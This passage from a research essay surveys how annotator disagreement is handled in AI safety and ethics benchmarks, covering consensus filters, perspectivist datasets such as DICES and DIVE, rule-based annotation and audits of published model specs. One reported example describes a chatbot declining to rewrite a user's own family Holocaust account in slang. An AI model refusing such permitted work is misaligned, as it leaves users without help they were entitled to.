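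The study is only indirect evidence for consensus filters, since AI models and rules of thumb, not human votes, decided what to remove. Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Removing those pairs may well improve models, but that is little evidence about removing pairs that involve contested values. Yeh and Li also concede that preference data has no ground truth, so they couldn't measure how many good pairs each method deleted.

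Some of what a filter removes may be useful to a more capable model. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) dropped the preference pairs that their models found hardest to learn and raised win rates on a standard chatbot test by 9–16%. Swapping the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, which suggests that wrong labels were not the main problem. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. If that trend continues, today's much larger models would gain less from this kind of filtering, though the pairs a model finds hard are not always the ones people disagree about.

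An average can also rise while performance on contested items falls, especially if the test set was filtered too. In the worked example, the unanimity filter left 464 clear items and 35 contested ones. Suppose new training data raises the model's accuracy on clear items from 98% to 99% but lowers it on contested items from 60% to 50%. Its score on the filtered test rises from 95.3% to 95.6%, while its score on the original mix falls from 82.8% to 79.4%.

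### Whose judgment to test

A chatbot with users all over the world can't share everyone's opinions. Holding it to judgments that nearly everyone accepts seems fairer than letting one group of annotators decide contested questions for everyone. The ETHICS team followed this idea when it chose uncontroversial topics for *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Bowman and Dahl write that a team that goes further and tests for social bias has to decide which attributes to cover, such as race or disability, and that this often means "choosing which group of people to align oneself with on a political issue".

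Yet Bowman and Dahl think teams should test for such biases, arguing that leaving out a plausible and harmful bias is also a political choice, whether or not anyone intended it. Much the same applies to filtering. Users can still ask the chatbot the lock question after it is deleted from a test. The developer and the people who label the training data still influence the answer, but outsiders can no longer use the benchmark to check it.

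Annotators may also agree on something that many users would dispute. Bowman and Dahl mention caste, which names often signal in India but non-specialists elsewhere can easily overlook. Five annotators who don't recognise a surname might unanimously call a caste insult harmless, and the item would pass the strictest filter with the wrong label. Widely shared judgments also change, as American attitudes to race, gender and disability have within living memory. A benchmark of shared values therefore needs a broad group of annotators and occasional updates. The ETHICS team accepts part of this criticism and, in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, calls for future work to involve more stakeholders and more diverse values.

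### Clear cases as a minimum

Evaluators can reject a model that approves of plainly cruel acts without knowing how it handles dilemmas. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. It gives them scenarios with two morally defensible courses of action and penalises neither choice. It assesses whether they choose consistently and coherently, and whether they are correct in unambiguous cases.

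Models can still fall short of this minimum. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested how models respond to nudges to change their answers. They gave way more readily to nudges towards the right answer than towards the wrong one on factual questions, but about equally to both on moral questions. To check whether ambiguous questions explained the difference, the study looked only at questions on which at least seven of nine models had originally agreed, and the pattern remained. On an index where 1 means that the direction of the nudge made no difference, the models scored 1.77 on factual questions and 0.94 on moral ones. Agreement among models is only a rough sign that people would agree too, but a test of clear cases could catch this weakness.

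Passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient. BERT-large, for instance, did well on the clear commonsense items in ETHICS but could barely tell contested posts from clear ones. Easy items also become less informative as models improve. Going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but Bowman and Dahl note that detecting the smaller gain takes about a hundred times as many test items. Vendrow and colleagues reply that a test without bad items stays useful until models answer every item correctly. That is a good reason to keep such tests, but two models with perfect scores could still treat the lock question very differently.

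### Stating the scope

Many of these objections concern how people interpret a score rather than whether clear items belong in a test. A benchmark of clear cases is sound if its makers present it as one and its users treat it as one. Vendrow and colleagues define reliability only for questions that are "unambiguous and clearly defined". *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* says it assesses knowledge of basic moral concepts, and calls itself "just a first step toward creating ethical AI". A high score on the paper's benchmark, ETHICS, is therefore evidence that a model can predict uncontroversial moral judgments, but not that it is aligned in general, since it may still do things it correctly predicts people would consider wrong, or handle contested requests badly.

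*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) uses such items more cautiously. It selects items from ETHICS and compares both the labels that people and models choose and the reasons they give, so accuracy is only part of the evidence. A model might reject an excuse that most people also reject, but for a reason that few of them share.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman proposed that every gold standard should come with an estimate of how many of its labels are noise. A team that filters for agreement could also report the number of annotators, the rule it applied and the share of items it removed. Readers could then tell whether a score of 95% covers nearly all the candidate requests or only those the annotators agreed on.

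## The case for keeping disagreement in the data

Readers can't learn who disagreed, or about what, from the number of items a filter removed. Many researchers would rather keep the contested items and the votes on them. Their view, called perspectivism, is that annotator disagreement can carry information, so teams should preserve it, model it and account for it when they evaluate systems.

### How the view developed

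Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued against the assumption that every item has one correct label. They asked crowdworkers which relation a medical sentence expressed between two terms. The workers all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus, but were divided over one that said that when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. The second sentence hints that antibiotics treat typhus without saying so, and Aroyo and Welty took the split vote as a sign of this vagueness. They thought stricter guidelines would only push annotators into choices they might not believe in.

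Aroyo and Welty instead kept all the votes on an item and scored each label by dividing its votes by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts. With three votes for "harmful" and two for "harmless", the question about opening locks would score 3/√(3² + 2²), or about 0.83, for "harmful" and 0.55 for "harmless". A unanimous label scores 1. They then kept unclear sentences in training and testing but gave them less weight, so even this early alternative to filtering reduced the influence of contested items, though less than removing them would.

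Basile and colleagues applied the argument to benchmarks and replied directly to Beigman Klebanov and Beigman and to Bowman and Dahl. They think testing only easy items raises scores by hiding the task's complexity. They want classification to be evaluated with a tolerance similar to that in machine translation, where researchers have long accepted several correct translations of one sentence. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses "human label variation" to cover disagreement, subjectivity and items with several plausible answers, and argues that such variation affects data, modelling and evaluation. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) sets out perspectivism as a research programme.

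By 2026 there was enough literature for Xu and Jurgens to survey more than 110 works. They found that the field was moving from inferring one true label towards predicting how annotators' votes divide. They also cite a survey by Frenda and colleagues, which found that few datasets with individual votes include any information about who the annotators were. More such datasets have appeared since.

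### Three forms of perspectivism

Under the weak form of perspectivism, teams only have to release every vote, as the Swiss4Arg team did. Even someone who thinks every item has a right answer can support this, because individual votes help researchers find mistakes.

Under the middle form, teams would train and score models on label distributions. A model would predict what share of people call the lock question harmful, and teams could score that prediction in several ways. If the true share is 60%, an estimate from five annotators has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for 100 annotators.

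The strong form of the argument is that some items have no single correct answer. Two people could know exactly who is asking about the lock, and why, and still disagree about how much risk a chatbot should accept.

Cabitza and colleagues use "weak" and "strong" differently. They call a project weakly perspectivist if it collects many judgments, even if it then reduces them to one label, and strongly perspectivist if it keeps all the labels through training or benchmarking. A team can therefore be strongly perspectivist in their sense without denying that a right answer exists.

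Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that disagreement is useful even on complex questions of fact. An outvoted minority may know the most about the subject. Fazelpour and Fleisher use the term "perspectival homogenization" for development practices that suppress relevant disagreement without good reason.

### How a minority disappears from a test

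The argument from representation concerns people who share a judgment that most others reject. Suppose 80% of a population belongs to one group and 20% to another. The groups agree on 900 of 1,000 items. On the other 100, everyone in the smaller group says "harmful" and everyone in the larger group says "harmless". A team draws five annotators at random for each item.

Under majority vote, the smaller group's answer becomes the gold label only if at least three of the five annotators happen to come from that group, which occurs about 6% of the time. The group casts a fifth of the votes but decides only about 6 of the 100 disputed labels. The table compares a model that always gives the larger group's answer with one that always gives the smaller group's.

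| Rule | Disputed items left | Of these, labelled "harmful" | Score of model siding with the 80% | Score of model siding with the 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all, majority vote | 100 | 6 | 99.4% | 90.6% |
| At least 4 of 5 agree | 74 | 1 | 99.9% | 92.4% |
| All 5 agree | 33 | 0 | 100% | 96.5% |

A member of the smaller group would judge the first model wrong on 100 of the 1,000 items, always in the same direction, but the benchmark gives it a nearly perfect score under every rule.

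A unanimity filter keeps a disputed item only if all five annotators come from the same group, which in practice means the larger one. It deletes the other 67 disputed items because both groups voted on them. The smaller group fares better than under majority vote in one respect, since only 33 labels contradict its judgment instead of 94. But the test also loses most of the items that could have revealed the conflict.

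The result would be different if a random 20% of people dissented on each disputed item. Each person would be in the minority on about 20 of the 100, and would disagree with the first model on about 2% of the whole test. When the same 20% always dissent, they disagree with the model on 10% of the test, and everyone else always agrees with it. Both cases have the same 80/20 label distribution on every disputed item, so researchers need to know which votes came from the same annotator to tell them apart. A team that publishes only the distributions leaves out information that the representation argument depends on.

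Real dissent is probably a mixture of the two. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and each disagreed with the majority on at least 11% of them, which suggests that at least some of the dissent was scattered. Judgments of harm may be different, and researchers can check this with two datasets.

### DICES and conversation safety

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents an unusually large number of ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. One part of the dataset has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from 173 raters in the United States and India. The other has 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 raters in the United States. The team aimed to spread these 123 raters equally across twelve groups defined by age and by race or ethnicity. It then removed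 19 of them for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and similar problems. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the team counted that rater's rating of the conversation as "unsafe". Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation that Black and White raters judged differently. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of the Black raters but only 36% of the White raters. If a team drew five annotators from the White raters alone, a majority would call it unsafe about 25% of the time, compared with about 84% if all five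 were drawn from the Black raters.

The example included only 23 Black and 25 White raters, and Homan and colleagues presumably chose it because the gap was wide. Their main evidence is a statistical analysis of about 101,000 ratings from 252 people across both parts of the dataset. They found that race, gender and age affected ratings in combination, with particularly strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters reacted more strongly than others to how harmful a conversation was, although the study had only ten Indigenous raters.

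Trust and safety experts also labeled the 350 conversations, and their labels differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose unsafe and the majority chose safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. A team that recruits diverse annotators and then takes a majority vote can therefore get more lenient labels than its own experts would give.

### DIVE and image safety

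*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for AI-generated images. Its dataset, DIVE, contains about 32,000 ratings of 1,000 prompt-image pairs by 637 raters. The raters belong to 30 groups of roughly equal size, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale for how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

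The table gives the probability that a rater from one group gave a higher harm score than a rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gen Z higher than Gen X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All these differences are statistically significant, but with so many ratings even a tiny difference can be. The age difference is negligible, and the other two are small. They shrink when raters estimate other people's reactions, perhaps because many raters know that others see things differently.

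Small average differences can still change which images count as unsafe in a test. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters from one group and compared them with panels of everyone else. Of the 450 pairs about bias, Black, Latinx and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5–6%) that the other panels usually marked safe.

The team also measured whether people in a group agreed with one another more than with outsiders, using a ratio that is above 1 if they did. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters overall, and about 1.3 to 1.4 for Black millennials and Black members of Gen Z. Among groups defined by one or two characteristics, only these had results that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The evidence for shared dissent is therefore fairly good for Black raters and weaker for the others. Outside safety, *P1SCO* (2026) reports a similar pattern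 in more than 28,000 annotations of online social interactions, where demographically similar annotators agreed more with one another than annotators did overall.

Rastogi and colleagues then compared DIVE's raters with three ordinary safety checks, one by raters trained in safety policy and two by automated classifiers. All three missed many of the bias problems that DIVE's raters reported. In DICES, by contrast, the experts flagged more than the crowd. The reversal may be partly because the comparison used the higher of each DIVE rater's two harm scores. The team also had no demographic information about the policy raters, so it couldn't tell whether their training or their backgrounds explained the difference.

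Neither dataset shows how common such disagreement is among ordinary requests. The DICES conversations were deliberately provocative, and Rastogi and colleagues prioritized images that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

### The review of a "consensus trap"

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on data annotation and makes the much broader claim that majority voting is a primary site of "demographic discrimination". The paper argues that majority voting typically favours a Western, White and male perspective, and that standard agreement statistics reward teams for suppressing real differences.

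The review started with 30,897 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. A keyword search reduced these to about 3,040. Reading titles and abstracts left 489, and reading the full texts left 346. Three researchers then grouped these by theme and interpreted what the papers had in common.

This method shows well which problems researchers describe, but it can't show how often majority voting causes harm or how much. Munir and colleagues didn't pool effect sizes or count how many papers supported or contradicted their conclusion. They had also described aggregation as erasing nuance when framing their research questions. More than half of the 346 papers came from two conferences on human-computer interaction. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, contributed only 18, partly because the team applied a stricter keyword search to it.

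Some of the review's individual findings are more informative than its general conclusion. In one study it cites, changing the demographic make-up of a simulated jury altered 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. The choice of annotators clearly mattered, though most decisions stayed the same. The review also describes annotators who guess what the client wants because an unusual answer could cost them their pay. If this is common, even a complete record of votes understates how much annotators disagree.

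### Objections and replies

Keeping every vote also keeps careless mistakes and prejudice. Perspectivists do remove careless annotators. The DICES team removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same answer. Aroyo and Welty excluded workers who consistently disagreed with the crowd and generally didn't agree with any other worker either. Their rule protects a minority whose members agree with one another, but only if enough of them take part. In the 80/20 example, an annotator from the smaller group is the only one from that group on a panel of five about 41% of the time, and could easily look like a careless worker. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that telling sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

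Prejudice is harder to screen out because it can be consistent and widely shared. Fazelpour and Fleisher reply that only relevant disagreement deserves protection, but no one can tell from the votes alone which disagreement is relevant. Majority voting and filters also preserve any prejudice that most annotators share. Prejudice is a weak objection to publishing votes, because others can then find and exclude the prejudiced ones. It is a stronger objection to training on label distributions, because a model may learn to reproduce prejudice in proportion to how common it is.

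A model may also fail to learn a minority's judgments even when the team keeps the minority's votes. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar et al., 2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual annotators' ratings on 46 English datasets. The algorithms made larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with others, but not significantly larger errors for those who had supplied fewer ratings. Some of the dissenters may have been careless and therefore unpredictable, since the measure of disagreement doesn't distinguish random answers from sincere minority opinions. Still, the result suggests that a model trained on everyone's votes may not represent everyone equally well.

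Members of a demographic group don't all judge alike, which complicates any attempt to represent the group. Over a third of the White raters in DICES called the lynching conversation unsafe, and 30% of the Black raters didn't. Xu and Jurgens warn against inferring a person's judgment from their group's average, and cite research finding that moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that belonging to a marginalised group is different from having the insight people can gain from that position. Munir and colleagues want to replace demographic categories with fuller accounts of people's experience. The argument for representation still holds, because it concerns people who judge alike, whatever their demographics. Researchers can look for such people in the votes, as in work described by Cabitza and colleagues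 that grouped annotators by how similarly they had labelled hate speech.

A sample of annotators has no mandate to decide for everyone else. DIVE's equal groups are useful for comparisons, but an average of all its ratings represents no real population. The mix of raters can also reverse the majority verdict. At the rates in DICES, 53% of raters would call the lynching conversation unsafe if half were White and half Black, but only 43% would if 80% were White and 20% Black. Perspectivists can fairly reply that the annotators behind a single gold label have no mandate either. When a team releases individual votes with some information about the annotators, others can at least reweight the votes to match the population they care about.

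Public opinion is relevant to how a chatbot should answer the lock question, but even a perfect description of it wouldn't settle the matter. If 60% of people consider the question harmful, a developer could have the chatbot refuse or ask whose lock it is, or could let users choose how cautious the chatbot should be. Xu and Jurgens find a similar gap in the field's work on fairness, where researchers mostly describe differences between groups and rarely say which are acceptable. The developer still has to decide what the chatbot should do, and can then write down that decision and ask annotators to apply it instead of their own opinions.

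## The case for settling disagreement by written rules

A third view is that annotators should apply the developer's policy rather than their own values, since the developer has to settle on one policy anyway. If they still disagree, the developer learns where the policy is unclear.

### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, people give their own judgment, so the result works like an opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a written rule, which suits a company that wants a model to enforce its content policy. Röttger and colleagues consider neither better in general, but they criticise datasets that mix the two. If the instructions are vague and annotators fill in the rest, the labels neither survey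 opinion properly nor follow one policy.

A test of the difference used 200 Twitter posts that had each split three earlier annotators 2–1, so a unanimity filter would have deleted every one. Sixty crowdworkers in the UK, in three groups of 20, labelled the posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
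| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Same as control | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no real difference. The control group also disagreed about much the same posts as the descriptive group, so its members were probably still relying on their own opinions. With detailed guidelines, people agreed on most of the posts. The guidelines may not fully explain this agreement, because the prescriptive group, unlike the control group, was also told to disregard personal feelings. Still, many items that look contested under vague instructions evidently become easy to label under a full rule, so a team that filters them out loses usable items.

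### From a rule to a label

Suppose a team writes the rule "Label a request harmful if it asks how to enter property without the owner's permission." Five annotators apply it to the lock question and split 3–2. Röttger and colleagues describe such a split as "a call to action", because either someone misapplied the rule or the rule is inadequate. This rule doesn't cover requests that don't say who owns the property. The team could add "If the request doesn't mention an owner, assume the property belongs to the user, unless the request involves secrecy." This would make the lock question harmless and keep the request for a quiet break-in harmful. The annotators would then relabel the lock question and any earlier items the change affects, and the team would repeat the process until few splits remain.

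Small changes in wording can matter a lot. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studied this with AI models in place of annotators. The researchers turned 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into rules, then used five open models to judge whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model's verdict differed from the majority's in more than half of the conversations.

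The team then had a model reword five divisive rules. To compare the versions, they told a single judge model to read each rule in twelve different ways, such as narrowly or broadly. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if all twelve readings lead to the same verdict and 1 if they split evenly. A rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity" scored 0.413, about what it would score if one of the twelve readings differed from the rest in every conversation. The reworded version, "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", scored 0.033.

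Revising a rule to increase agreement can also weaken it. Another rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. The revision required only that they not "promote or condone" it, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. The new rule requires less, since a pasta recipe clearly complies with it but arguably not with the old one. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions nevertheless saw no substantial change in meaning. He et al. acknowledge that a more consistent rule may not match what its author intended.

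A team can adjudicate the item instead of revising the rule. In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale for JudiBench, which tests guard models on requests that may include images, and for its accompanying training data. In one of their examples, a user asks where the elevator is and the photo shows a fire. Annotators choose among four actions: allow, warn, review (ask for clarification or verification) and refuse. The examples share 15 core rules, some of which the team replaces to test the effect of a different policy.

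Two annotators from a pool of five labelled each item independently. They chose the same action for 23,787 of 27,819 items (85.5%, with a kappa of 0.755). The other 4,032 went to adjudication, as did 932 items on which the annotators agreed but a language model disagreed. For each of these 4,964 items, a sixth person and a second language model each proposed an answer. The three annotators who hadn't labelled the item then voted on the proposals without knowing which was which.

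A unanimity filter would have deleted the 4,032 split items and kept the 932 without further checking. Many of the splits were also mild. The most common was between allow and warn (1,468 items), and only 82 were between allow and refuse. If the annotators had only had to choose between going ahead (allow or warn) and holding back (review or refuse), they would have agreed on about 92% of items.

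Adjudication labels an item but doesn't by itself fix the rule, so annotators may disagree again on the next similar item. A team can reduce this problem by adding its decisions to the guidelines as examples, much as courts use precedents.

### Whether models follow the rule

A written policy is of little use if the model enforcing it would give the same labels under a different policy. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested this by having models label the same texts under different criteria. An appearance criterion covers offensive or explicit wording, an intention criterion covers the writer's harmful aims, and a demonstration criterion covers usable instructions for causing harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" is unsafe under the intention criterion but safe under the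 demonstration criterion, because it contains no instructions. Llama-3.1-70B labelled it unsafe under both.

The test covered four models and used texts from four moderation datasets. The results were worst on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. The last column covers only texts that should get different labels under the intention and demonstration criteria, and a model had to get both labels right.

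| Model | Accuracy on ToxicChat's original labels | Both labels right when the two criteria differ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 15% |

A model that ignored the criterion would score 0% in the last column, and one that flipped a coin each time would score 25%. On the other three datasets, the models scored between 22% and 53% on the same comparison. The original labels mix several kinds of harm, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can apply one particular rule.

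The labels treated as correct in this test are approximate. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, such as how specific any instructions were, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. When five people labelled 200 of the texts, their majority label matched the formulas' label 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. Errors in the labels are therefore unlikely to explain results as low as those on ToxicChat. Newer models may do better, though.

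Human annotators also found the criteria hard to apply. Pairs of annotators agreed on only 70% of the texts for appearance, 71% for intention and 83% for demonstration. The sample was chosen to include many difficult cases, but Röttger's team used detailed guidelines and reached 93.7% agreement on posts that were also difficult.

Training may help models apply written rules. JudiBench includes 24 pairs of cases in which only a rule changes and the correct action changes with it. The guard model that the JudiBench team trained got both cases right in 20 pairs, while two general-purpose Qwen models each did so in 4.

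A simpler kind of test gives a model a new policy and measures its accuracy. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) replaced their guard's safety policy with one on Wikipedia vandalism, and the guard classified 90% of 100 edits correctly without retraining. This is encouraging for developers who want to change their rules often, but it is weaker evidence that the guard followed the policy, since a language model can probably recognise much vandalism without being given a policy.

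### Where published rules conflict or run out

Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Researchers have begun to search such documents for situations where two rules conflict or no rule settles the matter.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and being honest about business risks. They scored how strongly twelve models' responses favoured each value, and the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

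Three AI judges checked the responses of the five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. A majority of the judges found that all five responses violated it in 0.7% of the scenarios where these models disagreed least, and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of problems in the spec, because five very different responses should normally include at least one that complies.

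They also found places where the spec gave too little guidance. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some models suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others offered no alternative, yet the judges found every response compliant.

The judges often disagreed, with a kappa of just 0.42. In one case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in Gen-Z slang, and the chatbot declined. One judge approved of the refusal, citing a passage that lets the model push back on requests that go against the user's interests. Another considered it a violation because the spec allows users to have their own texts transformed. Human annotators using the same document could easily split this way too.

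Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that disagreement between models is only indirect evidence about the rules. Models may differ because of their training, and a real conflict stays hidden if they all resolve it the same way. Xie's team therefore examined the text itself. They split the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules and grouped related ones that had equal authority, since the spec already ranks rules of different authority. They then had Claude Opus 5 look for concrete situations in which two rules applied and no response could satisfy both, and explain why exceptions and examples elsewhere in the spec didn't resolve the conflict.

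This produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five. In one, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", and a program will process the output. One rule forbids adding comments to such output, and another requires the model to point out false premises. In another, a user asks for a fictional monologue in favour of slavery. The model should follow creative requests without imposing a view, but should also state clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong.

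Five confirmed conflicts among 405 rules is not many. However, the method checks only for contradictions, not gaps, and may have missed some contradictions. The conflicts also involve cases on which careful annotators would disagree.

### Who decides what the rule is

High agreement under a rule shows that annotators apply it consistently, but not that the rule is right. The team with the lock question could have told annotators to assume that the property belongs to someone else, and they might have agreed just as well on the opposite label. A written rule moves the value judgment from the annotators to the people who write it. Röttger and colleagues warn that those people may disregard minority beliefs if they don't involve marginalised groups. Prescriptive labels can also hide a minority more thoroughly than a majority vote does. In the earlier 80/20 example, members of the smaller group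 would apply the rule like everyone else, so even a complete record of votes wouldn't show that they objected to it.

Letting the public write the rules only partly helps. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. He, Nadeem and colleagues note that the public proposed both that AI should accept people of all races and religions and that it should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The developers still had to decide which proposals to use. He, Nadeem and colleagues add that lawmakers answer to voters and courts, while nothing comparable constrains the people who write an AI constitution.

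Annotators also keep some of the power that the rules were supposed to take away. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tired user who asks for health advice. Annotators might want the answer to be accurate, to refer the user to a doctor and to avoid causing anxiety. They can accept all three principles and still prefer different answers, depending on which they put first. The paper warns of "alignment-washing", in which a list of principles creates a false sense of ethical compliance while annotators make the real choices unobserved.

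The best reply is that someone has to make these choices under any method, and a written rule at least makes them visible. Röttger and colleagues argue that people can review, challenge and disagree with a belief once it is in the guidelines. For example, Xie and colleagues could audit the Model Spec and report the five conflicts because OpenAI publishes the document. OpenAI responded positively and began internal discussions. Nobody could have audited a set of majority votes this way, because votes come without reasons.

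This reply works only if the rules are public and detailed enough to account for the labels. Facebook's 300 pages of moderator guidelines became public through a whistleblower in 2021. Publishing the rules also doesn't oblige a developer to change anything. A developer who wants to know how far users accept a policy can collect descriptive ratings separately and compare them with the prescriptive labels. If 90% of users considered the lock question harmless but the policy treated it as harmful, the developer would have a specific rule to defend or change.

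## How much disagreement is error and how much is real difference

The three views rest on different assumptions about why annotators disagree. If split votes are mostly mistakes, filtering them out cleans the data. If they are mostly sincere differences, filtering deletes what perspectivists want to keep. If vague instructions cause most of them, clearer instructions would help more than a filter.

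### Five reasons for a split vote

Suppose again that annotators split 3–2 on the lock question. One of them may have made a mistake, the instructions may be vague, or the annotators may have guessed differently about whose lock it is. If the task is to compare two answers, annotators may differ in taste, with some preferring a short answer and others a long one. Or they may differ in values, and disagree about how much risk of burglary is acceptable to help people who have locked themselves out.

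Among the causes of disagreement, only slips are clearly annotator errors. Unclear instructions and missing context are faults in the task that the team can try to fix. Differences in taste and values would remain even if every annotator were careful and well informed.

A single vote from each person can't reveal which of these happened. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, show why by breaking a label down into its sources:

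label = f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

Here μⱼ is the shared view of item j, and δᵢⱼ is annotator i's stable difference from that view. βⱼ is the item's difficulty, ρᵢ represents the annotator's general tendencies (such as strictness), and σᵢⱼₜ is momentary noise on occasion t. In a single dissenting vote, a considered opinion (δ) looks the same as a moment of distraction (σ). If the team asks the same person again later, only the opinion should remain.

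### Asking the same people again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 participants each completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. They saw the same six pairs of patients twice in every session, in shuffled order. On the three uncontroversial pairs, at least 99% of answers favoured the same patient, and participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they gave their usual answer only 86–88% of the time.

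We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much disagreement comes from people changing their answers. Someone who gives their usual answer with probability s will give two different answers on two occasions with probability 2s(1 − s). The last column shows the average of this probability over participants, calculated from the reported mean and spread of s.

| Controversial pair | Split of all answers | Two different people disagree | One person gives two different answers |
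|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63–37 | 47% | 20% |
| 2 | 53–47 | 50% | 19% |
| 3 | 72–28 | 40% | 17% |

Roughly 40% of the disagreement on these pairs comes from people changing their own answers, and 60% comes from stable differences between people. Someone who changes an answer hasn't necessarily made a mistake, so carelessness probably accounts for less than 40% of the disagreement.

A larger study of the same kind, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time. They were less consistent on pairs that their other choices suggested they would find hard. They were also slightly less consistent if they took longer to answer, the opposite of what haste would produce. Some participants relied on fewer factors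 in later sessions, but their choices alone can't show whether they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them.

People also change their minds about sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave people the same dilemmas three times, 6–8 days apart. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8–20% of participants switched sides.

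Preferences between chatbot responses may be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The sample is tiny, but the team found that slight preferences were very inconsistent. It therefore tested models only on pairs where annotators had called one response "much better".

Changing the form of the question can affect judgments as much as changing the annotator. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 annotators judge 720 pairs of responses, once by rating each response separately and once by choosing between the two. Annotators' choices matched the preferences implied by their own ratings 60% of the time, about as often as two different annotators making the direct choice agreed with each other (59%). The sets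 of items with strong disagreement in the two formats overlapped by only about a quarter, so a consensus filter would have removed largely different items depending on the format. The instructions were deliberately vague, which may have made the answers less consistent.

### Asking for reasons

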